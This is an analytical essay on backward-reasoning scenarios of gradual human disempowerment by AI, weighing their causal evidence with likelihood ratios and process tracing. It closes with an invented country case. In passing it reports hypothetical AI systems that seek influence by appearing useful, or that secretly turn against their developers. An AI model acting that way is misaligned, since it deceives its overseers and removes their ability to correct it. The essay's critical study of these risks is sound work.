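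*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a collapse without any influence-seeking machines. In its accumulative hypothesis, harm builds up gradually, the pattern Vredenburgh contrasted with sudden disasters, until some event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh reasons in both directions, fixing the collapse in the hypothesis and then telling a story that leads to it.

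The story is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

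Most of the gradual part has already happened when the story begins. An analyst who wants to know how society became so fragile will find each harm described but few of the decisions behind it. The end state also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy could be booming while people lose influence.

Wood's *Dateline* (2024) is the only one of the five accounts to reason backward throughout. Its narrator, an AI system cut off from the network and running out of power, explains on 1 January 2036 how humanity came to an end. Wood, a futurist, calls the scenario "self-unfulfilling", meaning that it should help readers prevent what it describes.

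The narrator lists warnings that people ignored. Some are real, such as the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which disrupted hospitals, and the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. Others are invented. In 2028 a group opposed to technology uses an AI system to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people, and governments still don't adopt the stricter AI law they have already drafted. A coalition for safe AI obtains pledges on audits and shutdown switches, but many who sign don't mean it, and a secretive developer outside the coalition builds superintelligence first.

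Wood identifies decision points better than the others do. News organisations could have published the story that whistleblowers brought them about the virus, and governments could have passed the law. But the real events in Wood's story look like warnings mainly because the reader knows the ending, just as Fischhoff's students thought a fact about the British officers mattered more once they had read that the British won. A detailed story is also more likely to be wrong somewhere. Wood has the United Nations hold a grand assembly called "AI: the people decide" in spring 2025, which did not happen. That doesn't refute the broader point that urgent issues can crowd out distant dangers.

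### Where the dates come from

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is the only one of the five to calculate when the loss becomes irreversible. The paper looks ahead to about 2049, after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sahoo describes three mechanisms that feed one another:

- AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers, so institutions neglect prevention.
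- Institutions lose the experts who could have judged or challenged the AI's decisions.
- The values that people gave the AI systems in 2026 stay fixed while people's own values change.

The reasoning runs forward. In the model, C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions it delegates to them:

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α)

Here δ is the yearly loss from delegating everything, and α is the additional loss in any year the capacity goes unused. In the baseline, δ is 8% and α is 9%, so an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year.

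Sahoo says recovery becomes infeasible once capacity falls below a threshold, but doesn't give its value in the text. The table assumes full delegation and constant disuse, and shows how long capacity would take to fall to each of two possible thresholds.

| Scenario | Yearly loss (δ + α) | Sahoo's time to irreversibility | Time to fall to 10% of the start | Time to fall to 5% of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
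| Slow | 3% + 2% = 5% | 40–50 years | 45 years | 58 years |
| Baseline | 8% + 9% = 17% | 15–20 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| Fast | 15% + 15% = 30% | 8–12 years | 6 years | 8 years |

This simple calculation comes close to Sahoo's dates, so the dates follow mostly from the assumed rates of loss. Sahoo acknowledges that the timing varies a great deal but argues that the endpoint doesn't, because all three scenarios cross the threshold. The equation guarantees that they will, because it has no term that could raise capacity, and anything that shrinks by a fixed percentage every year eventually falls below any threshold above zero.

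Suppose the institution starts with a capacity of 100 and trains enough people to add 5 points each year. At the baseline rate of loss, its capacity would settle at about 29 and never fall to 10. Whether people lose their influence for good therefore depends on whether institutions rebuild their skills, and the published equation assumes they never do. Sahoo reports that a complete redesign of government would let capacity recover, so that result must come from something the equation leaves out.

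In Sahoo's simulation, standard remedies, such as registers where people can challenge an AI's decision, delay the threshold to between 25 and 35 years, though a chart in the same paper gives 25 years, plus or minus 4. Either way, these remedies only slow the loss. Protected budgets for prevention delay the threshold to about 38 years.

The evidence for the rates is weak. For the loss from disuse, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd source for how quickly institutions lose expertise. Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover after the financial crisis. If the spending is classified correctly, this fits the idea that crises crowd out prevention. But it is little evidence about delegation to AI, which played almost no part in federal budgets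 for most of that period.

### Shared steps and shared reading

The accounts agree on many points. The table's last column is mostly inference, because only Wood often says who made the mistake.

| Step | Who includes it | Who could have chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or distorted information weakens the public's response | All five | Media companies and their regulators |
| Business interests weaken the political response | All five | Legislators |
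| Remedies fall short | All five | Whoever designs or funds them |
| Competition makes it costly to hold back | All but Kasirzadeh | Rival companies and states, by agreeing on limits |
| Systems become too complex for people to judge | All but Kasirzadeh | Institutions, by refusing systems their staff can't check |
| A sudden shock turns slow decline into collapse | Kasirzadeh, Christiano, Wood | Operators of power grids and other vital services, by keeping manual backups |
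| Visible problems crowd out prevention | Sahoo, Wood | Parliaments, by protecting some budgets |
| The state stops needing its citizens' taxes and soldiers | Kulveit and colleagues | Governments |
| AI systems learn to seek influence by appearing useful | Christiano | AI developers |
| Values stay fixed in AI systems | Sahoo | Officials who set the systems' goals |
| Governments shelve an AI law they have drafted | Wood | The governments concerned |

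This agreement is less impressive than it would be if the authors had worked separately. Kulveit and colleagues quote both Christiano and Kasirzadeh, and Sahoo cites all three. Sahoo and Kulveit's group share at least 11 references. Wood doesn't openly draw on the others, but writes about the same debates over AI safety.

Suppose a writer would include a step 90% of the time if it really leads to disempowerment, and 50% of the time if it only sounds plausible. If five writers working independently all included it, the odds that the step is a real cause would rise by a factor of (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19. If four of them had taken it from the same source, there would be only two independent opinions, and the odds would rise by a factor of about 3.

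Even that may be generous, because none of the five draws on an observed case of a society losing its influence to machines. They could agree on a step because it is easy to imagine. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers for the unstated assumptions behind futures in which AI threatens human existence. They note that these concerns were once confined to science fiction and now shape debates in technology, politics and the media. Writers can share such assumptions without citing one another.

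People also cite an argument because they find it convincing, so shared reading doesn't show that the accounts are wrong. But it does make the evidence each author brings more important than the number of authors who agree. Rentier states and the tobacco industry's campaigns are evidence regardless of who has read whom. All five accounts claim that remedies fall short, but that claim has less support. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it, Sahoo builds it into an equation, and the others mostly include it as part of the story.

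### Jedlička's critique

If remedies always fail in these accounts, the accounts may have left out whatever would make remedies succeed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh on these grounds. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that feedback in their accounts only ever makes things worse and that society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, and attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology drives history and people mostly adapt to it.

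Jedlička lists several social processes that could slow, divert or reverse the loss:

- People act on what they believe about a technology. Customers who think a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could similarly change policy before AI has done much harm.
- People organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.
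- Single decisions can set a long course, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.
- Countries differ. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways, so a single worldwide outcome is less likely.
- People may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, or feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it.

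Jedlička expects these processes to produce conflict, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost their work or independence. Expectations about advanced AI could also disrupt society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", so a prediction of disempowerment might help prevent it.

Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh wrote before Jedlička, so they don't answer the charge directly, but both discuss resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and work together to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They give three main reasons. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to win over politicians and the public. Those who refuse to hand over control would lose ground to those who agree. And a state with advanced AI might predict and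 shut down protests before they had any effect.

Jedlička's claim that they consider only harmful feedback is therefore too strong. They discuss corrections, such as having the state redistribute income, and argue that these can backfire. But they show only that a correction could fail, and hardly consider how one might succeed. Their arguments are also much more about whether people could stop the loss of influence than about whether people would notice it. People could ask AI systems whether they were losing influence, and honest systems would presumably tell them. But people would still have to agree on a remedy and persuade rival countries to adopt it too.

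Kasirzadeh's paper does include conflict, since the blackouts lead to protests, riots and wars. It also allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse, and for feedback that contains a crisis until the crisis grows too strong. But the conflict only speeds up the collapse. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, the government watches them more closely. Kasirzadeh does answer the related objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that today's societies are so interconnected that a failure in one region can quickly spread to the rest.

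Jedlička doesn't examine the other three accounts in detail. The criticism fits Sahoo's account best, because its equation has no term for rebuilding. Sahoo concedes that this kind of model can't capture revolutions or sudden regime changes. Christiano expects public pressure for reform but thinks it will be poorly directed. He also thinks countries that hold AI back will fall behind economically and militarily. Wood includes the most opposition, but all of it has to fail because the story ends in extinction.

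Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that societies that escaped past dangers may not be as lucky with AI that is smarter than they are. People could also lose influence slowly for a long time, as the gradual accounts describe, before unrest suddenly broke out.

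Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the historical examples by arguing that past economies and governments still relied on people. The 2023 strike put pressure on studios because they needed writers. If AI removes that need, resistance may fail where it once worked. But this applies only once the replacement is well advanced, and Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene now. While the welfare ministry's 400 claims officials still decide claims, a strike would hold up payments. If the AI system decides the claims and only 40 officials remain, claimants might not notice a strike.

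## Whether a backward path shows a cause or a belief

Jedlička and Kulveit's group disagree about whether strikes and protests could stop a loss of influence, and a more detailed story from either side wouldn't settle it. The dispute is about causes, and it isn't obvious that working backward can find any. The argument that it can has four parts:

1. Human disempowerment is possible.
2. An analyst can tell a coherent story that leads to it from the present.
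3. Each step in the story rests on a known mechanism, such as people losing skills they don't use.
4. The steps are therefore causes, and people can make disempowerment less likely by preventing them.

This argument is fairly convincing for the welfare ministry. It is easy to tell a story in which the ministry stops training officials, signs a restrictive contract, and can no longer take decisions back from its AI system. People do forget skills, and suppliers do write such contracts, so the ministry should probably keep some trained officials and refuse the contract. The argument is much weaker for a whole society.

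### Possible, coherent and plausible

Almost everyone can accept that disempowerment is possible, because "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that he put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. Someone who put it at one in a thousand would also call it possible.

Few stories fail the test of coherence. A novelist could write a coherent history of a country that runs on a perpetual motion machine. An engineer would reject it because physics rules out the machine, but nobody knows laws of society strict enough to rule out most steps in a story about 2060. Coherence mainly shows that the writer noticed no contradiction. Writing the story also tends to make the writer believe it more.

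Political scientists have drawn wrong conclusions from plausible mechanisms before, which matters here because the appeal to known mechanisms looks like the strongest part of the argument. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) looks at research on why some developing countries grew so quickly. Scholars most often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. While these countries were growing fastest, their governments all kept tight control over workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that this control helped growth.

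They had good explanations for it. One was that a move into heavier industry required people to consume less, so governments had to repress workers. Others were that foreign investors wanted a controlled workforce and that exporters needed cheap, disciplined labour.

Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes legal, to 4, where unions were banned or fully controlled by the government, or violence against workers was very severe. Among East Asian countries, differences in this score accounted for 56% of the variation in economic growth per person from 1960 to 1982. In a much larger group that included slow-growing countries from other regions, they accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Governments repressed labour about as often in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones.

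Geddes doesn't claim to have proved that repression has no effect, because other factors could be hiding one. But the mechanisms had made the pattern convincing, and it largely disappeared when Geddes added more countries.

The scholars had chosen cases by their outcome, which students learn not to do in statistics courses. Geddes writes that someone who studies only fast-growing countries collects "only half the information needed", because they learn what those countries have in common but not whether slow-growing countries have it too. Choosing countries by region had a similar effect, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year while African ones grew by 1.0%. An analyst who studies only the automated public agencies that made the news might make the same mistake, since journalists rarely write about the ones that worked.

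An analyst who works backward from 2060 breaks the rule more completely, because every case is a disempowered society that the analyst invented.

### How common a step is elsewhere

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of human disempowerment by 2060. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 end in disempowerment and 900 don't. The analyst works backward and finds two steps that seem important:

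| Step | Disempowered futures with the step | Other futures with the step | Chance of disempowerment given the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments rely on AI for advice | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 (60%) | 90 of 630, or about 14% |
| A law forbids officials to overrule AI systems | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 60 of 150, or 40% |

Seeing governments rely on AI advice should raise the estimated probability of disempowerment only from 10% to 14%, while seeing the law pass should raise it to 40%. But an analyst looking back from disempowerment sees only the second column, where reliance on AI advice looks like the more important step.

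The **likelihood ratio** measures this difference. It is how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | claim true) / P(sign | claim false)

The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for reliance on advice and 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 for the law. To update an estimate, the analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14%, and a ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. A sign with a ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, however often it appears in disempowered futures.

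Working backward supplies the top half of the ratio, but the bottom half requires an estimate of how often the step occurs in futures where people keep their influence, and nobody has records of those. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, makes a similar point about forecasting AI catastrophe. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but humanity hasn't been through the arrival of transformative AI before. The group also describes a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records debated existential risks for months, yet their estimates of the risk from AI didn't converge.

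A weak warning sign can still be a good place to intervene. Governments don't rely on AI advice in 370 of the 1,000 futures, and 10 of those (2.7%) end in disempowerment. The law is missing from 850 futures, and 40 of those (4.7%) do. If both steps are real causes and the futures are otherwise alike, preventing reliance would reduce the risk from 10% to about 3%, while preventing the law would reduce it to about 5%.

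The disadvantage is that people would have to prevent reliance in 630 futures, and in 540 of them it would have done no harm. They would have to prevent the law in only 150. The law is therefore the better warning sign and would probably take less effort to prevent, even though reliance contributes to more disempowered futures.

This calculation also depends on how often governments rely on AI advice in futures where humans keep their influence, which the analyst can't see. If they relied on it in 90% of those futures as well, preventing it would achieve nothing, but the history written backward from 2060 would look the same. And if cheap AI labour caused both the reliance and the loss of influence, preventing the reliance might not help either.

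### Many paths to one end

Social scientists call it **equifinality** when many different paths lead to the same outcome (Bennett and Elman 2006, in *Qualitative Research*). An analyst could therefore get every step of one story right and still know little about how people are most likely to lose their influence.

A real cause can also be rare among disempowered futures. Suppose disempowerment has four equally common routes, each with its own decisive step that appears in 25% of disempowered futures and 2% of the others. The likelihood ratio for each step is 12.5, so seeing any one of them should raise an estimate of the probability of disempowerment from 10% to 58%. But an analyst who looked only for steps that most disempowered futures share would discard all four. Shared steps are usually the best ones to prevent, if they are causes, but a step that belongs to a single route can be a much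 better warning.

Bennett and Elman also describe the reverse case, multifinality, in which the same condition leads to different outcomes in different contexts. Oil money seems to free some governments from relying on their citizens but hasn't ended democracy in Norway, and the medical implants in the RAND workshop's good future could equally have led to a bad one. A backward story that includes such a step should therefore list the other conditions needed for it to cause harm. Without them, a ministry would be unlikely to learn from the story whether its own situation is like Norway's.

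### Evidence from within a single case

Defenders of backward reasoning can point out that people often explain single events without a comparison group. A detective can solve a murder without studying households where nobody died. Political scientists call their version of this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", usually from within one case, and sets out four tests that earlier writers developed. Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer, John Straker.

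- **A straw in the wind** makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. Straker had a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about, which suggests he had a motive for fixing a race.
- **A hoop test** is one that the true explanation has to pass. A suspect called Simpson had to have a possible murder weapon, and he did. Passing doesn't show that he was guilty, but failing would have cleared him.
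- **A smoking gun** strongly supports an explanation, though its absence doesn't rule the explanation out. Someone drugged the stable boy's curried mutton, and since a maid had brought the dish, the plan must have begun in Straker's own household.
- **A doubly decisive test** confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single tests of this kind are rare in social science, but researchers can sometimes combine several tests to the same effect.

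These tests also work through likelihood ratios. The table gives made-up figures for a detective who starts with ten equally likely suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the suspect is guilty | Chance of it if the suspect is innocent | Probability of guilt if the detective finds it | Probability of guilt if the detective looks and doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
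| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 84% | 0.6% |

A hoop test can use cases chosen by outcome, even though the rule against choosing cases this way seems to forbid it. Suppose someone claims that people can't lose their influence unless governments stop needing workers. A single disempowered society whose government still needed its workers would refute this. Societies where people kept their influence have no bearing on the claim, so it makes sense to leave them out.

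A claim that a step raises the chance of an outcome needs a different test, which compares the probability of the outcome with and without the step. Geddes discusses the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which begins with military threats from abroad. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) notes that a foreign threat may make a revolution more probable without always causing one, and that Geddes's own data support this weaker claim. But the article accepts Geddes's criticism that Skocpol chose cases by their outcome, and adds that she didn't provide the data needed to compare the probability of revolution with and without a threat. Most claims about disempowerment are also claims about what makes it more probable. For example, few people would say that reliance on AI advice is strictly necessary for it.

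Process tracing also needs a real case. According to *The logic of process tracing tests in the social sciences*, analysts use these tests to help establish that an earlier event happened, that a later outcome happened and that the first caused the second. In a story about 2060, neither the outcome nor most of the earlier events have happened. Any evidence in the story, such as a revealing memo in a ministry's archive, was invented by the analyst, so it can't help establish what caused what.

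The tests also depend on background knowledge. Collier notes that Simpson's timid manner could clear him if timid people never commit savage murders, but would only cast doubt on his guilt if they occasionally do. People know far less about ministries that have used AI advice for 30 years than about timid suspects, so an analyst could easily treat a guess about such ministries as a decisive test. Studying a single case still involves comparison. Dowding writes that evidence for or against a hypothesis about a single case will involve claims about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

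Part of the defence survives, because an analyst who thinks a step is necessary can test this by trying to write a path to the same end state without it. If every step of the new path is as believable as before, the omitted step probably isn't necessary. The recession blamed for the dismissal of tax officials would fail this check, since the dismissals could happen without it. Failing to find such a path is weaker evidence that the step is necessary, since the analyst may simply lack imagination.

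Trying to tell a coherent story about disempowerment is a kind of hoop test. If several capable people tried hard and failed, that would be good evidence that disempowerment is out of reach. If they succeeded, that would be only weak evidence that it could happen, because they would probably come up with a coherent story even if it couldn't.

Analysts could also trace real cases on a smaller scale. If a public agency has tried to take a task back from its software and failed, it should have emails, contracts and staff who remember what happened. If lost skills caused the failure, someone must have asked for the task to be done by hand and found that nobody could do it. An analyst can check this, and might find instead that the staff were capable but the supplier refused to release the data.

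### Whether any evidence could count against the story

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticize a different AI story for lacking this kind of evidence. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and colleagues say the chapter with the main argument contains almost no research on real AI systems.

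They ask for predictions about earlier systems that people could check, and accept that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Without such predictions, they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning nothing anyone could observe beforehand would count against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour from today's chatbots shows little about their real motives, because companies trained them until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could doubt anyone's friendliness in much the same way. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

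In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies that no existing AI could survive without people or take over, so the fact that none has tried tells us little. This is reasonable, because if optimists and pessimists both expect today's systems to behave well, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and supports neither side. But it also means that the pessimists' theory hasn't yet passed a test that the optimists' theory would fail. Barnett and colleagues think the pessimists' theory most naturally predicts that people would sometimes catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, so the two sides also disagree about what the theory predicts.

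S.K. does offer some evidence from real systems. Barnett and colleagues say the bad behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, such as cheating and flattery, is distinctly human. S.K. replies that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals, which looks like an alien drive that people struggle to explain.

Another of S.K.'s replies is weaker. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can make AI safe by fixing problems in each version, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. S.K. responds with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company improves its systems version by version and doesn't notice when one turns against it. The scenario shows how the approach could fail, but it is one more story, and Barnett and colleagues had asked for evidence.

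Commenting on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader argues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that a logical argument about a future risk is still an argument. That is true, but the conclusion is only as well supported as its premises. Some of those premises are claims about how AI training works, which researchers can test now.

*Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* raises a more general objection to the charge of unfalsifiability. It holds that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it, so a theory that nobody can yet refute isn't necessarily bad science. Accepting this would mean dropping the word "unfalsifiable" from the complaint, but most of the complaint would remain, because Barnett and colleagues' main point is that the book presents little evidence.

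Their essay is about a sudden takeover. A gradual loss of influence over 30 years should be easier to test, since it ought to leave traces along the way. But a flexible analyst could make almost any evidence fit the story. They could read falling wages as a sign that the economy no longer needs people, and rising wages as a sign that the comfortable phase had begun. They could say that angry voters were losing their influence, and that contented voters had been persuaded not to mind.

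The remedy is to state in advance what the analyst expects to happen. For example, the analyst could predict that by 2036 the gap between how often popular and unpopular policy changes happen will have shrunk by a third in the countries that use AI most in government. Suppose this has a 70% chance if gradual disempowerment is under way and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the gap shrinks that much, an analyst who thought gradual disempowerment was 10% likely should raise that estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, the analyst should lower the estimate to 4%, and the prediction tests the analyst's belief only if they would accept that lower figure.

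### Ideas for other work to test

The best case for backward reasoning is that it produces hypotheses for other work to test. On this view, a path from 2026 to 2060 suggests possible causes, which are hard to investigate until someone has listed them, but it doesn't establish that any of them is a real cause. The scholars who thought labour repression caused growth had a hypothesis worth testing, but they mistakenly treated the cases that suggested it as proof.

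Some people who work on AI scenarios already see their task this way. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios partly because they help researchers choose which questions to forecast. One project it describes combined 14 features of the future, such as who leads AI development and how fast it happens, into more than 15 million possible scenarios. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as accurate as those forecasts.

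In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of relying on exact figures. They say that too few of the field's forecasts have known outcomes to judge how accurate its methods are. They also say that officials often ignore forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show them whether any particular action would change that chance.

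Backward reasoning could help with this because it identifies particular steps and the people who could prevent them. The welfare ministry could ask forecasters how likely it is to keep control of its decisions if it trains 100 officials a year, and if it trains none. The forecasters might still be wrong, but the ministry would be asking about something it can do.

This defence assumes that the exercise suggests ideas people wouldn't have had anyway. If analysts only write down what they already believed, simply listing their beliefs would be quicker. To find out whether the ideas are new, researchers would have to ask each analyst beforehand which causes they believe in and how strongly. After the exercise, people who hadn't taken part would test the steps it produced.

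| What researchers would look at | Result that suggests discovery | Result that suggests confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the finished path | Many are on nobody's earlier list | Nearly all are on someone's earlier list |
| Analysts who began with different beliefs | Their paths come to share steps | Each path matches its author's beliefs |
| Causes that analysts believed in beforehand | Analysts drop some of them | Analysts keep them all |
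| Confidence in the various steps | It rises for some and falls for others | It rises for almost everything they explained |
| Later tests of the new steps | More hold up than with another method | No more hold up than with another method |

New steps that fail every test would show only that the analysts were imaginative. If the steps that held up were ones the analysts already believed, the analysts were right, but not because of the exercise. The comparison with another method matters because any group that spends an afternoon thinking will have some new ideas. Suppose outsiders test ten new steps from a group that worked backward and ten from a group that worked forward. If six hold up from each group, working backward added nothing. If six hold up from the first group and two from the second, working backward probably helped, though with only ten steps each the difference could still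 be luck.

Some existing research measures part of this. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo experiment comes close to the last row of the table, because it compared two methods and the judges knew what had gone wrong on the real project. But the pre-mortem teams may have been reporting risks they had noticed before the exercise. The Reactor Safety Study had no comparison group, and the surveys proposed after the RAND workshop would cover the first four rows but not the last.

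Researchers could test many of the individual steps on a path to human disempowerment within a few years. For example, they could have half of a ministry's claims officials use AI advice and the other half work without it, then compare how well each group decides claims by hand after five years. It would be much harder to test whether lost skills in one ministry, a bad contract in another and fewer jobs elsewhere add up to a society whose people no longer have any influence. An analyst has to rely most on belief for that part of the path.

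## One disempowered future worked backward

This illustration works backward from one disempowered future to 2026. Its country, dates and figures are invented, and it gives no reason to think that this future is likely.

### The country in 2045

The country still holds competitive elections, and they still change who governs. AI systems propose and carry out most economic and administrative decisions. They draft the budget, decide benefit claims and tax assessments, award public contracts and approve most business loans. Ministers may legally refuse any of this, but the consequences would be too severe, so each new government ends up with much the same policies as the last. Training people to do the work again would take more than ten years.

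This end state covers government and the economy but not culture. It is milder than a permanent loss of influence, because the country could recover by the late 2050s. It does not specify whether the companies that own the systems still direct them. Officials would face the same obstacles either way, but anyone advising the owners would have to settle that question first.

The government raises and spends $200 billion a year and can borrow another $10 billion at short notice. In 2026, 50,000 officials do the work that AI systems do in 2045, and each costs $60,000 a year.

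### 2044: ministers can no longer afford to refuse

In 2044 a new finance minister wants to reject the system's draft budget because the governing party promised voters something else. The cabinet discusses the draft and accepts it.

The first obstacle is that too few people know how to do the work. The country could afford to pay 50,000 officials, which would cost $3 billion a year, or 1.5% of the budget. The second obstacle is tax. One of the companies that run the systems pays $20 billion a year in tax and could move to a neighbouring country, which would cost the government twice what it can borrow at short notice. Either obstacle is enough to stop the minister, so a country that wanted to keep its ability to refuse would have to remove both.

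To detect this early, the government could switch the system off in one agency for a month each year and record the cost. Counting how often ministers reject proposals would be a poor warning sign, since they may simply like the proposals. The threshold, beyond which reversing course becomes much harder, would be a refusal that costs more than $10 billion. Past that point, ministers would have to cut services before they could refuse anything. They would also bear the whole cost in their own term, while the benefits of regaining control would come an election or two later.

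A country could avoid this step by buying from several competing suppliers, so that it could refuse one system's budget and use another's. It would still depend on machines, but not on any one of them. The step is necessary in this exercise only because the end state includes it.

### 2042: too few people can do the work

Suppose an experienced official can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes four years. The number of capable officials then triples every four years. To get back to 50,000, the country would need four years if it started with 16,700, eight years with 5,600 and twelve years with 1,900. So if the number fell below about 5,600, the country would need more than a decade to rebuild.

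The country crosses that threshold in 2042, long before the last capable official leaves. About 5,100 people still know the work, and the services run well, so nobody sees much reason to worry. Agency heads could pay older officials to stay and teach, but their budgets don't include money for it. Some officials would leave even if offered the pay, rather than spend their last working years approving a machine's decisions.

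An agency can measure the number with a paper test like the welfare ministry's, but it would have to test each kind of job separately, because automation removes different skills from different jobs. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, considered what would remain of various jobs without the tasks Claude was already performing. Travel agents would lose the complex planning and keep the ticket purchases, whereas property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations. The people who stay may also get worse at checking the systems. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that prolonged automation may erode the skills supervisors need, and that constant requests for approval may make them less attentive. Theirs is a position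 paper, so it is better evidence that these effects are plausible than of how large they are.

Crossing the threshold is hard to undo because the country lacks teachers, and money can't produce them quickly. AI tutors might ease the shortage. If they let each official train eight newcomers at a time, the number of capable people would grow ninefold every four years, and the country could rebuild in eight years even from the 3,200 officials left in 2045. But the newcomers would be learning the job partly from the kind of system they are supposed to check, which may or may not matter.

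This step is also necessary by definition, since the end state includes a recovery time of more than a decade.

### 2040: the state stops depending on wages

In 2026 taxes on wages bring in half of the country's revenue, or $100 billion a year. As companies replace workers, parliament cuts payroll taxes to protect the remaining jobs and makes up the difference with a levy on AI companies. Both measures are popular. By 2040 wages bring in a tenth of revenue, or $20 billion.

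One measure of the change is how long the treasury could withstand a general strike, counting only lost tax. In 2026 a strike costs it $8.3 billion a month, so the $10 billion it can borrow lasts about five weeks. In 2040 the same money lasts six months. Few strikers can go that long without pay, so six months is a reasonable threshold, though it is a guess. Parliament can't easily go back to relying on wage taxes, because it can't tax wages that nobody earns, and the companies that pay the levy now have considerable influence over the next tax law.

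The levy complicates the search for remedies. EconoTimes notes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI-generated revenue as one way to limit the loss of human influence, but in this story a similar tax means the government no longer needs its workers. Which effect is larger probably depends on where the money goes. If it went into a citizen-owned fund and the government had to ask citizens for a share each year, the government would still need their consent. Norway kept taxing its citizens after it found oil, which suggests that a state can also choose to avoid this juncture.

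The exercise works without this step. In another version, nearly everyone keeps a job supervising machines and pays income tax, but ministers still can't refuse because nobody can do the work unaided. This version reaches the same end state and is closer to what researchers have seen in workplaces so far.

### 2028: agencies adopt the systems without a fallback

The 5,100 capable officials of 2042 are what remains of the 50,000 in 2028. Each year 15% of them leave, or lose the skill for want of practice, and agencies hire no trainees to replace them. After n years the number is:

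capable officials = 50,000 × 0.85ⁿ

This falls below 5,600 after 14 years. For the end state to arrive by 2045, agencies therefore have to stop hiring trainees by 2031. In this story they stop in 2028, when agency heads sign contracts for the new systems and the finance ministry counts every vacant post as a saving.

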